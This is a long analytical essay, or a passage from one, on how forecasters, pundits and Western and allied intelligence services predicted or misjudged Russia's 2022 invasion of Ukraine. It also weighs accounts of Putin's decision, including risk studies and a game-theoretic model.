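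Karlin's article *Regathering of the Russian Lands*, published nine days before the invasion, is probably the best-known forecast of this kind. Alexander says the people he reads treat it as the standard essay on how Putin thinks. Karlin based his argument on nationalism, but also on what Russia stood to gain or lose. According to Hanania, Karlin argued that Russia would gain from Ukraine's educated population, and that recognising the separatist republics and then stopping would be the worst policy. Karlin shared enough of Putin's aims to see benefits that Western analysts missed.

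Garry Kasparov, the former chess champion and opponent of Putin, had warned for years that Putin would attempt further conquests. Cowen credits him with understanding Putin's motives better than the academics did. However, a general warning repeated for years is little help in predicting when an invasion will happen, and it would have sounded equally urgent in years without one. Cowen does not quote a probability or date from Kasparov.

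Other analysts started from the same ideas and predicted that Putin would not invade. Radix UK's *Putin will not invade Ukraine. This is why* accepted that he did not consider the Ukrainians a nation and thought of Kyiv as a Russian city, but concluded that he had no intention of invading. A forecaster who believes that a ruler regards a people as his brothers could expect him either to reclaim them or to shrink from bombing them.

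Russian propaganda also misled some people who followed it closely. A Guardian Weekly article carried by Magzter describes a dispute between "troop watchers", who saw the forces at the border and warned of invasion, and "TV watchers", who noticed that Russian television was not whipping up war hysteria as it usually did before an attack. The TV watchers took official rhetoric seriously, and its mildness led them to expect no war.

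The analyst at RANE made the more common mistake of dismissing the rhetoric. He treated Russian claims about Nazis in Kyiv as a way to extract concessions, partly because he found them ridiculous. He also gave too much weight to 2008 and 2014, when Putin had said he was protecting ethnic Russians and had stopped at limited gains. He later concluded that a ruler can protect a minority by seizing a border region, but a ruler who claims that the neighbouring government itself is Nazi has a reason to overthrow it. This distinction is sensible, and a forecaster could apply it to another leader's speeches, but the analyst drew it only after the invasion, and no one has counted how often leaders use such language without marching on a capital.

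Cowen's forecasts were less definite than his later argument might suggest. On 17 February he wrote that Putin had staked too much to walk away with nothing, and would do the minimum needed for a strong chance of wrecking Ukraine. Cowen admitted that this left a broad range of outcomes. He says that he and many others knew by December that war was coming, but that he could not always publish what he knew. On the day of the invasion, he predicted that Putin would go on to seize land further north, perhaps in eastern Estonia, unless the war in Ukraine went badly enough to stop him. The war did go badly, so events never really tested this forecast. Alexander complained that Cowen was much vaguer than Hanania or Karlin while claiming credit for foresight.

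### What Mearsheimer predicted

Mearsheimer's reputation for having predicted the war rests on what he said years earlier, but he did not predict a full-scale invasion. In a 2014 *Foreign Affairs* essay, he argued that Western policy had provoked Russia, but that Putin surely understood that trying to subdue Ukraine would be like swallowing a porcupine. In a 2015 lecture at the University of Chicago, he warned that the West was leading Ukraine down a path that would leave it wrecked, but said that Putin was much too smart to try to conquer it.

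Cowen fairly credits Mearsheimer with foreseeing "the very real possibility of a war". Mearsheimer correctly predicted a dangerous and lasting conflict over Ukraine's ties to the West. But much like the mistaken forecasters of 2022, he reasoned that Putin would be too sensible to try to take the country, given the losses it would bring. His later claim that Putin never meant to conquer all of Ukraine is consistent with this reasoning, but he still has to explain the advance on Kyiv, which he did not foresee.

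### Why few people got both the invasion and the resistance right

Karlin and Hanania both foresaw the invasion but badly misjudged what would happen next. Hanania thought Ukraine might fall as Kabul had in 2021, and argued that a flat country with a low birth rate would not produce an insurgency. He later suspected that his argument about an insurgency had been wishful thinking. He also underestimated the Western response.

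The forecasters on Metaculus had predicted the invasion well, but they predicted the course of the fighting badly. On the first day of the invasion, they put the chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April as high as 90%. A few days later they still put it at 69%. They also gave a 71% chance that Russia would take at least three of six large cities by June, but it took only two of them, Kherson and Mariupol.

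Many military specialists shared the error. The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?* quotes scholars at CSIS who wrote in November 2021 that Russian forces could "overrun Kiev in a matter of hours". In January *The Economist* suggested that Russia might reach Kyiv as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad in 2003. Kofman and Massicot later joined a discussion, published as War on the Rocks' *Strange Debacle* (2022), of how analysts had misjudged the Russian army. Cohen and O'Brien's CSIS study criticises the experts for their confidence as well as their mistake, and argues that pessimism about Ukraine's chances held back military aid before the war. In reply, The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) argues that the start, course and end of a war are inherently hard to predict.

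Forecasters who expected Ukraine to fight hard, such as Luttwak, Timofeev, and Illarionov and Waller, often expected no invasion. They may have estimated Russia's odds of victory themselves and assumed that Putin had reached the same figure, which would explain the pattern. To predict both the invasion and the resistance correctly, a forecaster would have had to give Russia a poor chance of success, say 40%, and expect Putin to believe it was much higher, say 70%.

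Alexander searched quickly for a pundit who had publicly predicted both the invasion and Ukraine's resistance, and found none. Clay Graubard, a superforecaster, seemed to have been right about the invasion without making a wrong forecast about the resistance. Alexander suspected that many correct predictions came from a bias that happened to match events. Left-wing critics of American intelligence, such as Michael Tracey and Matt Taibbi, had distrusted its warnings because it had been wrong before. Hanania and Karlin had political reasons to think Russia was strong and the West weak, which made them more likely to expect an attack and less likely to imagine that Ukraine could stop it.

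## What intelligence services predicted before the 2022 invasion

American and British intelligence services warned months in advance that Russia would invade Ukraine. They could intercept Russian messages and recruit agents, unlike the scholars and bloggers who forecast in public. They shared much of what they learned with allied governments, several of which still expected no full-scale attack. This comes close to a natural experiment, because officials who had seen much of the same evidence made opposite forecasts.

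### What Washington and London saw

American officials were already worried in April 2021, when Russia first massed troops near Ukraine. According to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones 2026), Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, thought Putin was considering military action, possibly a limited incursion. The worry faded after Russia announced a withdrawal and Biden met Putin in June. In July, American officials took Putin's essay on Ukraine as a sign that his thinking had changed.

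In September Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise, Zapad-2021, that was larger than in earlier years. American military analysts noticed that the mix of forces was also unusual. Afterwards British officials saw that some important units had stayed in Belarus with large stocks of ammunition.

In mid-October 2021, Biden's advisers used intercepts, human sources and satellite images to brief him in detail on a Russian plan for a winter attack on several fronts. Two forces would take Kyiv from the north within days, and Russian military intelligence would eliminate Zelensky and install a friendly government. A third force would advance west to the river Dnieper, and a fourth would come up from Crimea. Russia was already stockpiling food and munitions for its troops. Some administration officials still thought Russia only meant to intimidate Ukraine, but most of the evidence indicated an attack,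 and the British agreed.

The Americans were more alarmed in October than in April because they had much better evidence of what the troops were for. The number of troops does not explain the change, since Ukrainian sources had counted as many as 80,000 in the spring and OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022) puts the force at 90,000 in early November.

The United States released more of this evidence in early 2022. In January it announced that Russian intelligence was recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials to run the country under occupation, and it named four people. Later that month it disclosed that Russia was building field hospitals and stockpiling blood. In February it revealed a Russian plan to film a fake massacre of Russian speakers, with actors playing mourners, and use it as a pretext for war.

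### Burns's mission to Moscow

At the start of November, Biden sent CIA director William Burns, a Russian speaker and former ambassador to Moscow, to tell Putin what the Americans knew and how they would respond to an invasion. Putin was isolating in Sochi because of the pandemic, so Burns spoke to him by phone from the Kremlin. John Sullivan, then the US ambassador, went with Burns to confront other Russian officials. Sullivan recalls in Harvard Gazette's *Imagining a different Russia* (2024) that the officials denied any plan to attack while boasting of their country's military strength.

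Burns left Moscow believing that Putin had decided to attack, and told Biden so. He thought Putin saw that "the window was closing" on his chance to control Ukraine. Putin also had reasons to think the moment was favourable. Germany was about to change chancellors, President Emmanuel Macron of France was facing an election, and Russia had built up reserves that would help it withstand sanctions.

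This was a judgement about Putin's mind, but the reasoning resembles Powell's commitment problem, in which a ruler attacks because he expects his position to weaken. Putin had also told Burns privately in 2008 that Ukraine was "not even a real country", but a remark that old did not help predict when he would invade.

The official American judgement was more cautious than Burns's. In December Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Putin had not yet decided whether to invade, and this remained the prevailing view into January. Burns described his conclusion in an oral history that Politico published a year after the invasion, so he may remember being surer than he was.

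### Why other governments doubted the warnings

At a summit in Rome at the end of October, Biden told the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy about the intelligence. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In mid-November Haines briefed the ambassadors of NATO's 30 members. French and German officials asked why Russia would invade and said it would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the troops it had gathered. Others thought the build-up was an exercise or a way to frighten Ukraine, or expected at most a limited attack. Britain, Canada and the Baltic states supported Haines.

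French military intelligence had followed the build-up since the autumn exercise. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of France's defence staff, told Le Monde after the invasion that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They had not ruled out an invasion, but they expected Russia at least to wait for better weather. Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 senior officials in five countries and at NATO headquarters for *Blinded by Bias*. They found a widespread belief in the French government that a large war would be irrational and therefore unlikely.

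The doubters mainly argued that Putin was largely rational and so would not attempt a plan that was likely to fail. In Shaun Walker's reconstruction of the crisis, published by the Guardian in February 2026 and based on over 100 interviews, a French ambassador says the allies differed over "what was in Putin's head".

A German official similarly told the Financial Times that Germany's intelligence matched that of the Americans and British, who assumed that Putin would act, but added that "we see it slightly differently". In late January Bruno Kahl, head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, said that Moscow had not yet decided and that thousands of scenarios remained open. American officials had also been saying that Putin had not decided, so the two governments disagreed mainly about what he would do next.

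On 16 February the BND told a parliamentary committee that Russia was ready to attack but had not given the order. Kahl later said his service had by then been confident that a large invasion was coming. But he was in Kyiv when it began, and a hastily arranged special forces mission reportedly had to bring him out.

Accounts differ on whether Poland expected a full-scale invasion. Sweijs and colleagues list it with the Baltic states among the governments that thought one likely. But LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that only Britain and the Baltic states heeded the American warnings. The Polish government may have come to accept the warnings during the winter.

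Ukrainian officials disagreed with one another. On 20 November Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, said publicly that Russia was preparing to attack in January or February, and that his service's estimate of the timing nearly matched the Americans'. Zelensky doubted it. He found the warning too vague when the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, briefed him in early November. He also thought that if the danger were so urgent, the United States should have sent better weapons much earlier. In late January he still regarded the Russian build-up as psychological pressure.

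Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack to come in the Donbas. They thought the force north of Kyiv was a diversion, partly because it looked too small to isolate and capture the city. Russia did attack north of Kyiv, and its troops there at first outnumbered the defenders by about 12 to 1.

### Access, Iraq and the fear of panic

The Americans and British had more intelligence than their allies, so their correct prediction doesn't by itself show that they understood Putin's psychology better. The United States gave its allies assessments but seldom the raw material behind them, for fear of exposing its sources. Allies who asked for more proof got only some of it.

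Of the 22 NATO members that Sweijs and colleagues classify, ten thought a full-scale invasion likely. These include the United States, Britain and Canada, which share intelligence closely with other English-speaking countries in the Five Eyes. Most of the other seven are geographically close to Russia. But Hungary and Slovakia, which border Ukraine, did not expect a full-scale invasion, while the Czech Republic did, although it is not in the Five Eyes. Access to Five Eyes intelligence and geography therefore explain only part of the pattern.

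Some officials also distrusted the Americans and British because they had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. That memory "hung over all the discussions", according to the Washington Post account quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022). The US government had also just overestimated how long the Afghan government would survive. An official who discounted the warnings for these reasons could doubt that Russia would invade without having any particular view of Putin.

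The faulty intelligence on Iraq in 2003 is a weaker explanation for France's doubts than it first appears. Most of the senior French officials of 2022 had been far from power then, and American and British intelligence on terrorism had since served France well. Anyone could also see the Russian troops in commercial satellite images. The allies mostly agreed that the build-up was real but disagreed about its purpose.

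John Keiger suggests in The Spectator that European services may have told their leaders what they wanted to hear, since Germany and Italy depended on Russian energy and French companies had invested heavily in Russia. If so, the services did what Putin's advisers did to him. But Keiger's suggestion does not explain why Zelensky doubted the warnings, because he had no such stake in good relations with Moscow.

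Zelensky had reason to sound more doubtful in public than he was. He thought talk of war was causing panic in the markets, and estimates of the economic damage exceeded $15 billion. He also feared that a general mobilisation would let Putin claim that Ukraine was provoking a fight. He later said that if he had sown chaos before the invasion, people would have fled and the Russians would have devoured the country. Valery Zaluzhny, the commander-in-chief, wanted to mobilise faster, but political leaders held him back.

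Zelensky's public statements are therefore poor evidence of what he expected, and his private remarks are better. When Biden warned him that the Russians were likely to attack Kyiv, he reportedly answered, "No they aren't."

### Watching the army and reading the man

The successful forecast came more from watching Russia's preparations than from understanding Putin. Jones writes that the American agencies had no clear understanding of Putin's intentions, although they had penetrated the upper levels of Russia's political, military and intelligence leadership. Several former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted the United States had access to Putin's communications. They thought the agencies had more likely overheard other people in the Russian government and army, since a large invasion requires orders to many officials, who must then inform others.

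Secret preparations are better evidence of an intention to invade than troop counts, which could not rule out a bluff. A ruler who only wants concessions gains little by secretly choosing people to govern an occupied Kyiv, because the plan puts no pressure on his opponents unless they learn of it.

Plans to fake an atrocity also help distinguish a bluff from a real attack. In *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine*, Gurantz (2024) draws on Richard Ned Lebow's distinction between crises in which a government threatens war to make its opponent back down and crises in which it has already chosen war and is looking for an excuse. A film of a staged massacre is more useful to a government that means to attack than to one that is bluffing. But Gurantz thinks governments try to justify themselves in every crisis, and Putin could have used the same film as a pretext for a limited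 operation in the Donbas.

Two analysts can interpret such evidence correctly and still disagree. In an invented example, an American analyst puts the chance of a full-scale invasion at 30%, while a French analyst who thinks Putin is too sensible to order one puts it at 5%. Both then learn that Russia is secretly recruiting a government for Kyiv. They agree that the chance of such recruitment is 60% if Putin intends to invade and 10% if he does not. The American's estimate should then rise to 72% and the French analyst's to 24%. A second, independent piece of evidence that is equally strong would raise the estimates to 94% and 65%.

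An analyst's model of the leader matters less as evidence of preparations accumulates. French military intelligence did not accept that Russia would invade until the evening before the attack, after its allies had passed on precise information.

The doubters also relied on a model of Putin, in which he weighed the losses as they did. This error is known as mirror imaging. In her preface to the study by Sweijs and colleagues, the strategy scholar Beatrice Heuser writes that even the Biden administration found it hard to believe that Putin would sacrifice Russia's prosperity for romantic ideas about a greater Russia. If she is right, the Americans forecast the invasion while still doubting the motive that Cowen considered important. They could do this as long as they didn't rule out an attack just because it looked irrational.

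Putin and his officials made misleading statements in talks. According to Heuser, Putin told Biden in early December and the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, at the end of January that he had no intention of invading. In mid-February, French and German diplomats still took the continuing negotiations as a sign that he might hold back. Russian diplomats either did not know his plans or were concealing them.

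Russia's preparations gave only a rough idea of when it would attack. Estonia's foreign intelligence service judged that Russian forces would be ready from the second half of February and would then need only a political decision. The Americans were less careful and told allies to expect an attack around 16 February. Jones argues that the Americans disrupted Russia's plans and delayed the invasion by publishing their intelligence. If so, some of their wrong dates may have been right when they gave them, but outsiders cannot check this. If Putin had called off the invasion, the Americans would have had similar trouble proving that he had ever intended it.

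### Right about the attack, wrong about the defence

The American services misjudged what would happen after the invasion. Biden's military advisers expected Ukrainians to fight hard but thought Kyiv would fall. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalls a warning that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days. Before the war, American officials estimated that 3,000 to 10,000 Russian soldiers would die. By August 2023 they privately put the number of dead at about 120,000, though by then the war had lasted eighteen months.

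Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight and called this "a bad assessment". The Intercept reported in October 2022 that some American analysts had not made the same mistake.

The Americans' best evidence came from inside the Russian government and army, where people also expected a quick victory. It could show what Russia planned, but not whether the plan would work. Analysts can count an army's tanks more easily than they can judge its morale and command, which become clear mainly in battle. The Americans also knew less about Ukraine's forces than about Russia's. After the Afghan army collapsed in 2021, they may have been reluctant to trust another partner to hold out.

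This error may have helped them forecast the invasion, as it helped Hanania, but it cannot fully explain their forecast. Sweijs and colleagues found that French officials also overrated Russia's army and underrated Ukraine's resilience, yet did not expect a full-scale war.

In October 2021, American intelligence indicated that Russia believed it could take Kyiv in 72 hours. The Americans could take this confidence into account without sharing it, whereas many French, German and Ukrainian officials expected Putin to share their own doubts about the plan. A forecaster using a psychological model needs to know about such beliefs, and the Americans learned of this one by spying rather than by inferring it from Putin's essays or temperament.

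### Reviews and reforms in Europe

In March 2022 France removed General Eric Vidaud, the head of its military intelligence. Press reports cited inadequate briefings on Ukraine, but he had held the post for only seven months, so the missed forecast may not have been the only reason. A French Senate committee later published its lessons from the first year of the war in *Ukraine : un an de guerre* (Perrin and Todeschini, 2023). In Germany Kahl defended the BND but conceded that the Americans and British had been "a little more courageous" in their assessments. In August 2023 the vice-chancellor, Robert Habeck, publicly complained about the BND's misjudgements.

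Britain changed how it communicates its intelligence. In a short assessment published on 17 February 2022, its defence ministry said that Russia could still invade and was showing no sign of withdrawing. After the invasion the ministry issued such assessments daily, with a link explaining what its words for probability mean, which makes it easier to check afterwards whether a forecast was right.

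Sweijs and colleagues, working under a research agreement with the Dutch foreign and defence ministries, recommend ways to counter seven psychological biases, including mirror imaging and groupthink. Heuser advises analysts to start from an adversary's own view of the world. This advice is sensible, but the researchers studied a single crisis whose outcome they already knew. If they had studied the build-up of April 2021, which ended in a withdrawal, they might have found just as many biases among those who feared an attack.

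## What has become known about Putin's decision

American and British intelligence services learned what Russia was preparing but knew much less about why Putin had chosen it. More evidence has come out since the invasion, though historians still lack the Kremlin's own records. Most of the new evidence comes from Ukrainian and Western officials, Russian defectors, and Putin and his ministers, all of whom have reasons to slant their accounts.

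### The reports Putin received

Russia's security service, the FSB, commissioned opinion surveys across Ukraine in February 2022. Nick Reynolds and Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute in London saw the original documents through the Ukrainian authorities and described them in the institute's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*. In the surveys, 27% of Ukrainians trusted the presidency and 11% trusted parliament. The 40% who said they would not defend the country lived disproportionately in the south and east, and about half of them expected to "adapt and survive" in a war.

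The same surveys also contained warnings that Ukrainians might resist. They found that 68% of Ukrainians supported the army and 51% thought it could repel an invasion. People in Kyiv, which Russia needed to capture, had high trust in civic and volunteer organisations. Reynolds and Watling add that peacetime surveys reveal little about how people will feel once an invader bombs them.

These surveys came too late to explain why Russia began planning an occupation. The FSB's Ukraine section became a full directorate responsible for that planning in July 2021, according to a later RUSI report summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Russia had a secret plan to wipe Ukraine off the face of* (2022). The directorate had earlier surveys to work from, but outsiders do not know how much of their detail reached Putin.

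Intelligence officers appear to have overstated Russia's prospects. RUSI's *Russia’s spy operations have a major weakness* (2023) describes how officers habitually exaggerated successes and hid weaknesses from their superiors. They had reported, for example, that their network of agents in Ukraine would actively help Russia if it invaded. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* cites similar accounts from two defectors, Boris Bondarev, a diplomat, and Gleb Karakulov, who had served in Putin's guard service. Neither was a senior adviser, so their accounts are better evidence of the general culture than of what Putin heard about Ukraine.

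The head of Russia's foreign intelligence service asked Putin to delay the invasion, saying the service needed more time to prepare, but Putin refused, according to RUSI research reported in Starr FM's *Russian spies more effective than army say experts* (2023). If this is true, flattery alone cannot explain Putin's decision, because he overrode at least one warning.

Putin also seems to have expected mild sanctions. Driedger and Polianskii point out that the sanctions imposed after 2014 had cost Russia an estimated 2.5% to 3% of its annual output but largely spared oil and gas. Within about a year of the annexation of Crimea, work began on Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. Russia most likely left its reserves in Western institutions because Putin misjudged the sanctions, but moving so much money might also have revealed the plan.

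### Five assumptions that had to hold together

Cancian, writing for CSIS, thinks critics judge Putin's expectations too much by how the war went. He gives prewar evidence for each of the five assumptions he attributes to the Kremlin. Russia had reformed its army after a clumsy campaign in Georgia in 2008, and the army had then performed well in Crimea and Syria. Ukraine's army had done badly in 2014 and still relied almost entirely on Soviet-era equipment. American efforts to arm the Syrian opposition had been a fiasco, and the Afghan forces that the United States had trained for twenty years had collapsed six months before the invasion. Cancian thinks Russia might still have won if its troops had secured Hostomel airfield outside Kyiv or if Zelensky had fled.

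Some of this evidence is weaker than Cancian suggests. For instance, his description of Ukrainian speakers as Catholic makes the country look more neatly divided than it was, because most of them are Orthodox.

The assumptions also look less reasonable together than they do separately. If the plan needed all five to be true, and each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. The real plan may have been able to succeed despite one or two errors, and the assumptions were probably linked, so its chance of success could have been much higher. Still, Cancian's claim that each belief had some support is compatible with Driedger and Polianskii's claim that the Kremlin was far too certain of the result.

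In *What Led to Putin's Blunder in Ukraine?* (Belfer Center, 2023), Simon Saradzhyan checks six possible causes of the invasion, taken from studies of earlier interventions by Russia and other countries. He thinks three probably contributed: Putin saw growing threats to Russia's vital interests, may have thought he had run out of non-military options, and expected a war to succeed. Saradzhyan did not find that Putin acted to save face, to protect his popularity, or because Russia had become more powerful.

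Saradzhyan thinks over-optimism about the war may have been the most decisive of the three causes, because there was plenty of public evidence that it would be hard. All three are things Putin believed, although the first is also the starting point of most interest-based accounts.

### The growing risks of Russia's wars

Driedger and Polianskii's claim that Russia had been taking growing risks comes from a separate 2023 study by Driedger. He compared the risks Russia accepted in planning its attacks on Georgia in 2008, on Crimea and eastern Ukraine from 2014, and on Ukraine as a whole in 2022. These included the risks of a foreign backlash, of losing support at home and of becoming trapped in a longer conflict. He drew on policy documents, speeches, expert literature and interviews with Russian, Ukrainian and Western policymakers. He found that Russia had accepted continuously more risk since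 the mid-2000s, though he still saw some caution in the 2022 invasion.

It is hard to distinguish a leader's willingness to take risks from a mistake about the odds. A leader who believes he has a 90% chance of winning does not think he is taking a great risk, even if his true chance is 40%. Driedger reports that his result holds after he accounts for miscalculation.

Larger stakes could also explain part of the trend. A leader who is neutral about risk will accept a 40% chance of success if he would gain more than one and a half times as much from success as he would lose from failure. If Putin had come to value control of Ukraine more highly, he could have taken a bigger gamble in 2022 than in 2014 without becoming fonder of risk. The study also covers only wars that Russia started, so crises in which it held back, such as the one in spring 2021, could not lower the trend.

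The trend Driedger describes began more than a decade before the pandemic, and he warns against explaining the invasion only by recent events or by Putin himself. Putin's isolation during the pandemic, which many Western commentators blamed for the invasion, may still have contributed to this last and largest step. Western security officials have said that even supposedly prominent Russian security advisers were startled to hear what Putin had told foreign counterparts.

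### Was Ukraine slipping out of reach?

The main interest-based explanation is that Putin attacked because he expected Ukraine to become harder to control. Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defends a version of it in Russia Matters' *Putin's Preventive War* (2025). He reasons that if the war was preventive, Russia's whole foreign policy establishment should have seen Ukrainian membership of NATO as a threat, and Russia should have first tried to stop it by other means. Russia's fears should have had some basis, and its chance to act should have been shrinking. Posen thinks the evidence meets all four conditions. He points to the military ties between Ukraine and NATO countries, which had grown closer since Russia took Crimea.

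Roberts argues in *‘Now or Never’* that Putin foresaw a later war with both Ukraine and NATO, and judged that fighting immediately was less dangerous. *Orthodoxy, Empire and Security* quotes Putin in 2015 recalling a rule from the streets of Leningrad: "if a fight is inevitable, it pays to strike first." The remark fits Roberts's account, but it does not indicate when Putin would come to see a war as inevitable.

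The obvious objection is that Ukraine was not about to join NATO. Before the invasion, German Chancellor Olaf Scholz told Putin that Ukraine would not join in the next thirty years. Matovski (2023) adds that Putin's foreign minister had said publicly that Russia did not see NATO's expansion into the Baltic states as a threat. Matovski also doubts that Russia's elite truly feared or hated the West, because they kept so much of the country's wealth there.

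The argument that Russia had a closing window in which to coerce Ukraine does not depend on Ukraine joining NATO. In *The Plot to Destroy Ukraine*, Watling and Reynolds (2022) considered membership unlikely but expected Western training, weapons and industrial cooperation to make Ukraine steadily harder to coerce. The elite's wealth abroad does not establish what Putin himself feared, since few of its owners may have had a say in the decision.

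Wanting to act before an opportunity passed also doesn't explain what Putin wanted to achieve. He would have had reason to hurry whether he wanted to keep Western forces away from Russia's border or to bring back a people he considered Russian. *Plan Z* identifies four issues on which these two accounts lead to different predictions, and finds that the evidence on each is hard to reconcile with a war fought mainly for security.

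In *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Rhamey, Lanoszka and colleagues, 2025), Seva Gunitsky argues that blaming NATO for the invasion contradicts Mearsheimer's own theory, offensive realism. Under that theory, great powers try to dominate their regions whenever they are strong enough, whether or not anyone has provoked them.

Others in the Russian elite shared both aims. In 2008 William Burns, then the American ambassador, reported that he had met no one in that elite who saw Ukraine's entry into NATO as anything but a direct challenge. Watling and Reynolds describe the belief that Moscow should control Ukraine as pervasive among the former intelligence officers who run the Kremlin. McFaul argued in 2020 that Putin had a unique operational code that made him more prone to conflict than other leaders. Alexander Lanoszka replies that other autocrats with similar institutions around them might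 behave the same way. If he is right, a forecaster could have learned much from Putin's type of regime without studying Putin himself.

### Mearsheimer and Rosato's case that the decision was rational

In *How States Think* (2023), the source of their UnHerd extract, Mearsheimer and Rosato ask whether the decision to invade rested on a credible theory and came from real deliberation, their two tests of rationality. They consider a theory credible if it is logical, makes realistic assumptions and has substantial evidence behind it. They think Putin met the first test because he reasoned from the balance of power.

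They also point out that Russia first tried diplomacy, with its demands of December 2021, and that American officials, too, expected a quick Russian victory. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls Putin irrational because he failed. But he could not use a theory of why Ukraine mattered to predict whether the invasion would work, and he made his worst mistakes on that question.

Their evidence of deliberation is weaker. They cite the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, who said that the state's usual decision-making mechanism was "fully employed", but he was unlikely to say otherwise. They also cite Burns's 2008 report, which shows that the elite agreed about NATO but not that anyone debated an invasion fourteen years later. Their own standard requires "robust and uninhibited debate", yet they accept that Putin made the final decision with a handful of like-minded confidants. They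 reply that leaders often do this in a crisis.

Roberts grants that the invasion of Ukraine was arguably a rational response, but he thinks his point about Hitler's worldview applies to Putin too. A war fought for security is not necessarily rational in Mearsheimer and Rosato's sense. They call the 2003 American invasion of Iraq non-rational, although Posen's essay *Putin's Preventive War* lists it among earlier preventive wars.

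The greater problem for a forecaster is that opposite choices can both be rational by this definition. Mearsheimer has long condemned NATO's expansion, but The American Conservative quotes him and Rosato as judging the decision to expand rational, because both supporters and opponents had credible theories. A forecaster who knew in January 2022 that Putin would act rationally in this sense would still not have known whether he would invade.

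Even if most states were non-rational, it would still be possible to predict what they will do unless their leaders erred at random, contrary to what Mearsheimer and Rosato warn.

### A game fitted to the invasion

Rosa and Benati model the invasion as a game in which Russia and Ukraine each decide whether to stand firm or concede, and NATO, which in their model includes the United States, decides whether to support Ukraine. They rank the eight possible outcomes for each player, giving 8 points to the best and 1 to the worst.

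In the 2022 game, Ukraine does better by standing firm whatever the others do, because conceding would mean losing its independence. That leaves Russia and NATO with these payoffs:

| | NATO does not support Ukraine | NATO supports Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Russia holds back | Russia 3, NATO 6 | Russia 2, NATO 4 |
| Russia invades | Russia 8, NATO 1 | Russia 1, NATO 2 |

No pair of choices is stable. If NATO stays out, Russia gains by invading. If Russia invades, NATO prefers to support Ukraine, and Russia would then rather hold back. Once Russia holds back, NATO prefers to withdraw its support, which again makes invading worthwhile for Russia.

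In the only equilibrium, neither side can be sure what the other will do. Russia invades with a probability of 2/3, and NATO supports Ukraine with a probability of 5/6. NATO then gets an average of 2.67 points whether or not it supports Ukraine, and Russia gets an average of 2.17 whether or not it invades, so neither can do better by changing its choice. Rosa and Benati conclude that the outcome was unpredictable in early 2022.

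They warn readers not to take the probabilities literally, because the points show only the order of preference. For example, if NATO considered the conquest of an unsupported Ukraine far worse than any other outcome and valued it at −10 instead of 1, the ranking would stay the same, but the probability of invasion would drop from 67% to 14%.

In the game, if Russia's new preference for fighting an unsupported Ukraine over accepting its surrender were the only change since 2014, NATO would still stay out and Ukraine would still give way. War becomes possible because Ukraine now prefers fighting to surrender, and NATO now prefers supporting Ukraine to letting it fall. Rosa and Benati would say that both preferences changed because Russia now wanted the whole country. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about Russia's aims that they made before doing any calculation.

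In a second version of Rosa and Benati's model, neither Russia nor NATO knows exactly what the other stands to lose. They use this version to attribute the war to Russia underestimating the chance that the West would support Ukraine. Their interest-based model therefore relies on the same kind of false belief emphasised by Saradzhyan and by Driedger and Polianskii.

### What a forecaster could have known in January 2022

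Much of the evidence for Putin's interests was already public in January. A forecaster could have read about Western arms deliveries, the sparing of Russian oil and gas from earlier sanctions, and Russia's success in Crimea and Syria. The security of Putin's regime was also publicly known, but according to the War on the Rocks article, many analysts treated it as background instead of a reason to expect more risk. A forecaster could also have compared Russia's earlier wars, as Driedger later did.

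A forecaster could not easily have discovered how confident Putin was. A public poll from December 2021 found that three in four Ukrainians considered Russia a hostile state. From such polls, a forecaster could have judged that an occupation would go badly, but not that the Kremlin expected it to go well. The best evidence of that confidence came from spying before the invasion and, afterwards, from defectors, Ukrainian officials and the course of the war.

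Anyone who noticed in January that Russia had left reserves in the West could have been misled into thinking an invasion less likely, since a government expecting severe sanctions would normally move its money first.

Writing as outsiders on 15 February 2022, nine days before the invasion, Watling and Reynolds described the closing window and suggested that fear of further losses might lead Russian officials to escalate even if they expected serious harm. Their report was based partly on interviews in Ukraine that month. They also reported that Dmitry Kozak, a longtime ally of Putin, had been chairing meetings to coordinate the campaign against Ukraine for over a year.

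They warned of a serious risk that Russia would seize the country and expected Ukrainians to fight. But they thought Moscow's first choice was to make Ukraine give up its sovereignty through economic and political pressure, with an invasion as the alternative. The long preparations do not show when Putin decided to invade, because he may have wanted the option ready in case pressure failed.

### Where the accounts would forecast differently

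Mearsheimer and Rosato, Cancian, and Saradzhyan largely agree about what happened. Putin thought Ukraine was moving into a hostile camp, expected an invasion to solve the problem and was wrong about how it would go. Mearsheimer and Rosato call this rational, Cancian calls it rational but risky, and Saradzhyan calls it a blunder. A decision can fit all three descriptions, and choosing a different one would not have changed anyone's forecast.

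Forecasters' views of Putin's aims would have affected their forecasts. A forecaster who shared Mearsheimer and Rosato's view that Putin did not mean to conquer all of Ukraine might have expected a smaller war, and should have thought an invasion much less likely if the West had credibly promised to keep Ukraine neutral. Someone who thought Putin wanted to control the country would have expected such a promise to make little difference.

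The accounts also differ on what might have deterred Putin. If he was misinformed, Western governments might have stopped him by convincing him that Ukraine would fight and that sanctions would be severe. If he knew the dangers and was willing to gamble, they would have had to increase his likely losses. Burns's warning in November 2021 did not stop him. He may not have believed it, or he may have believed it and thought Ukraine was worth the losses.

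## Other surprise attacks and threats that were not carried out

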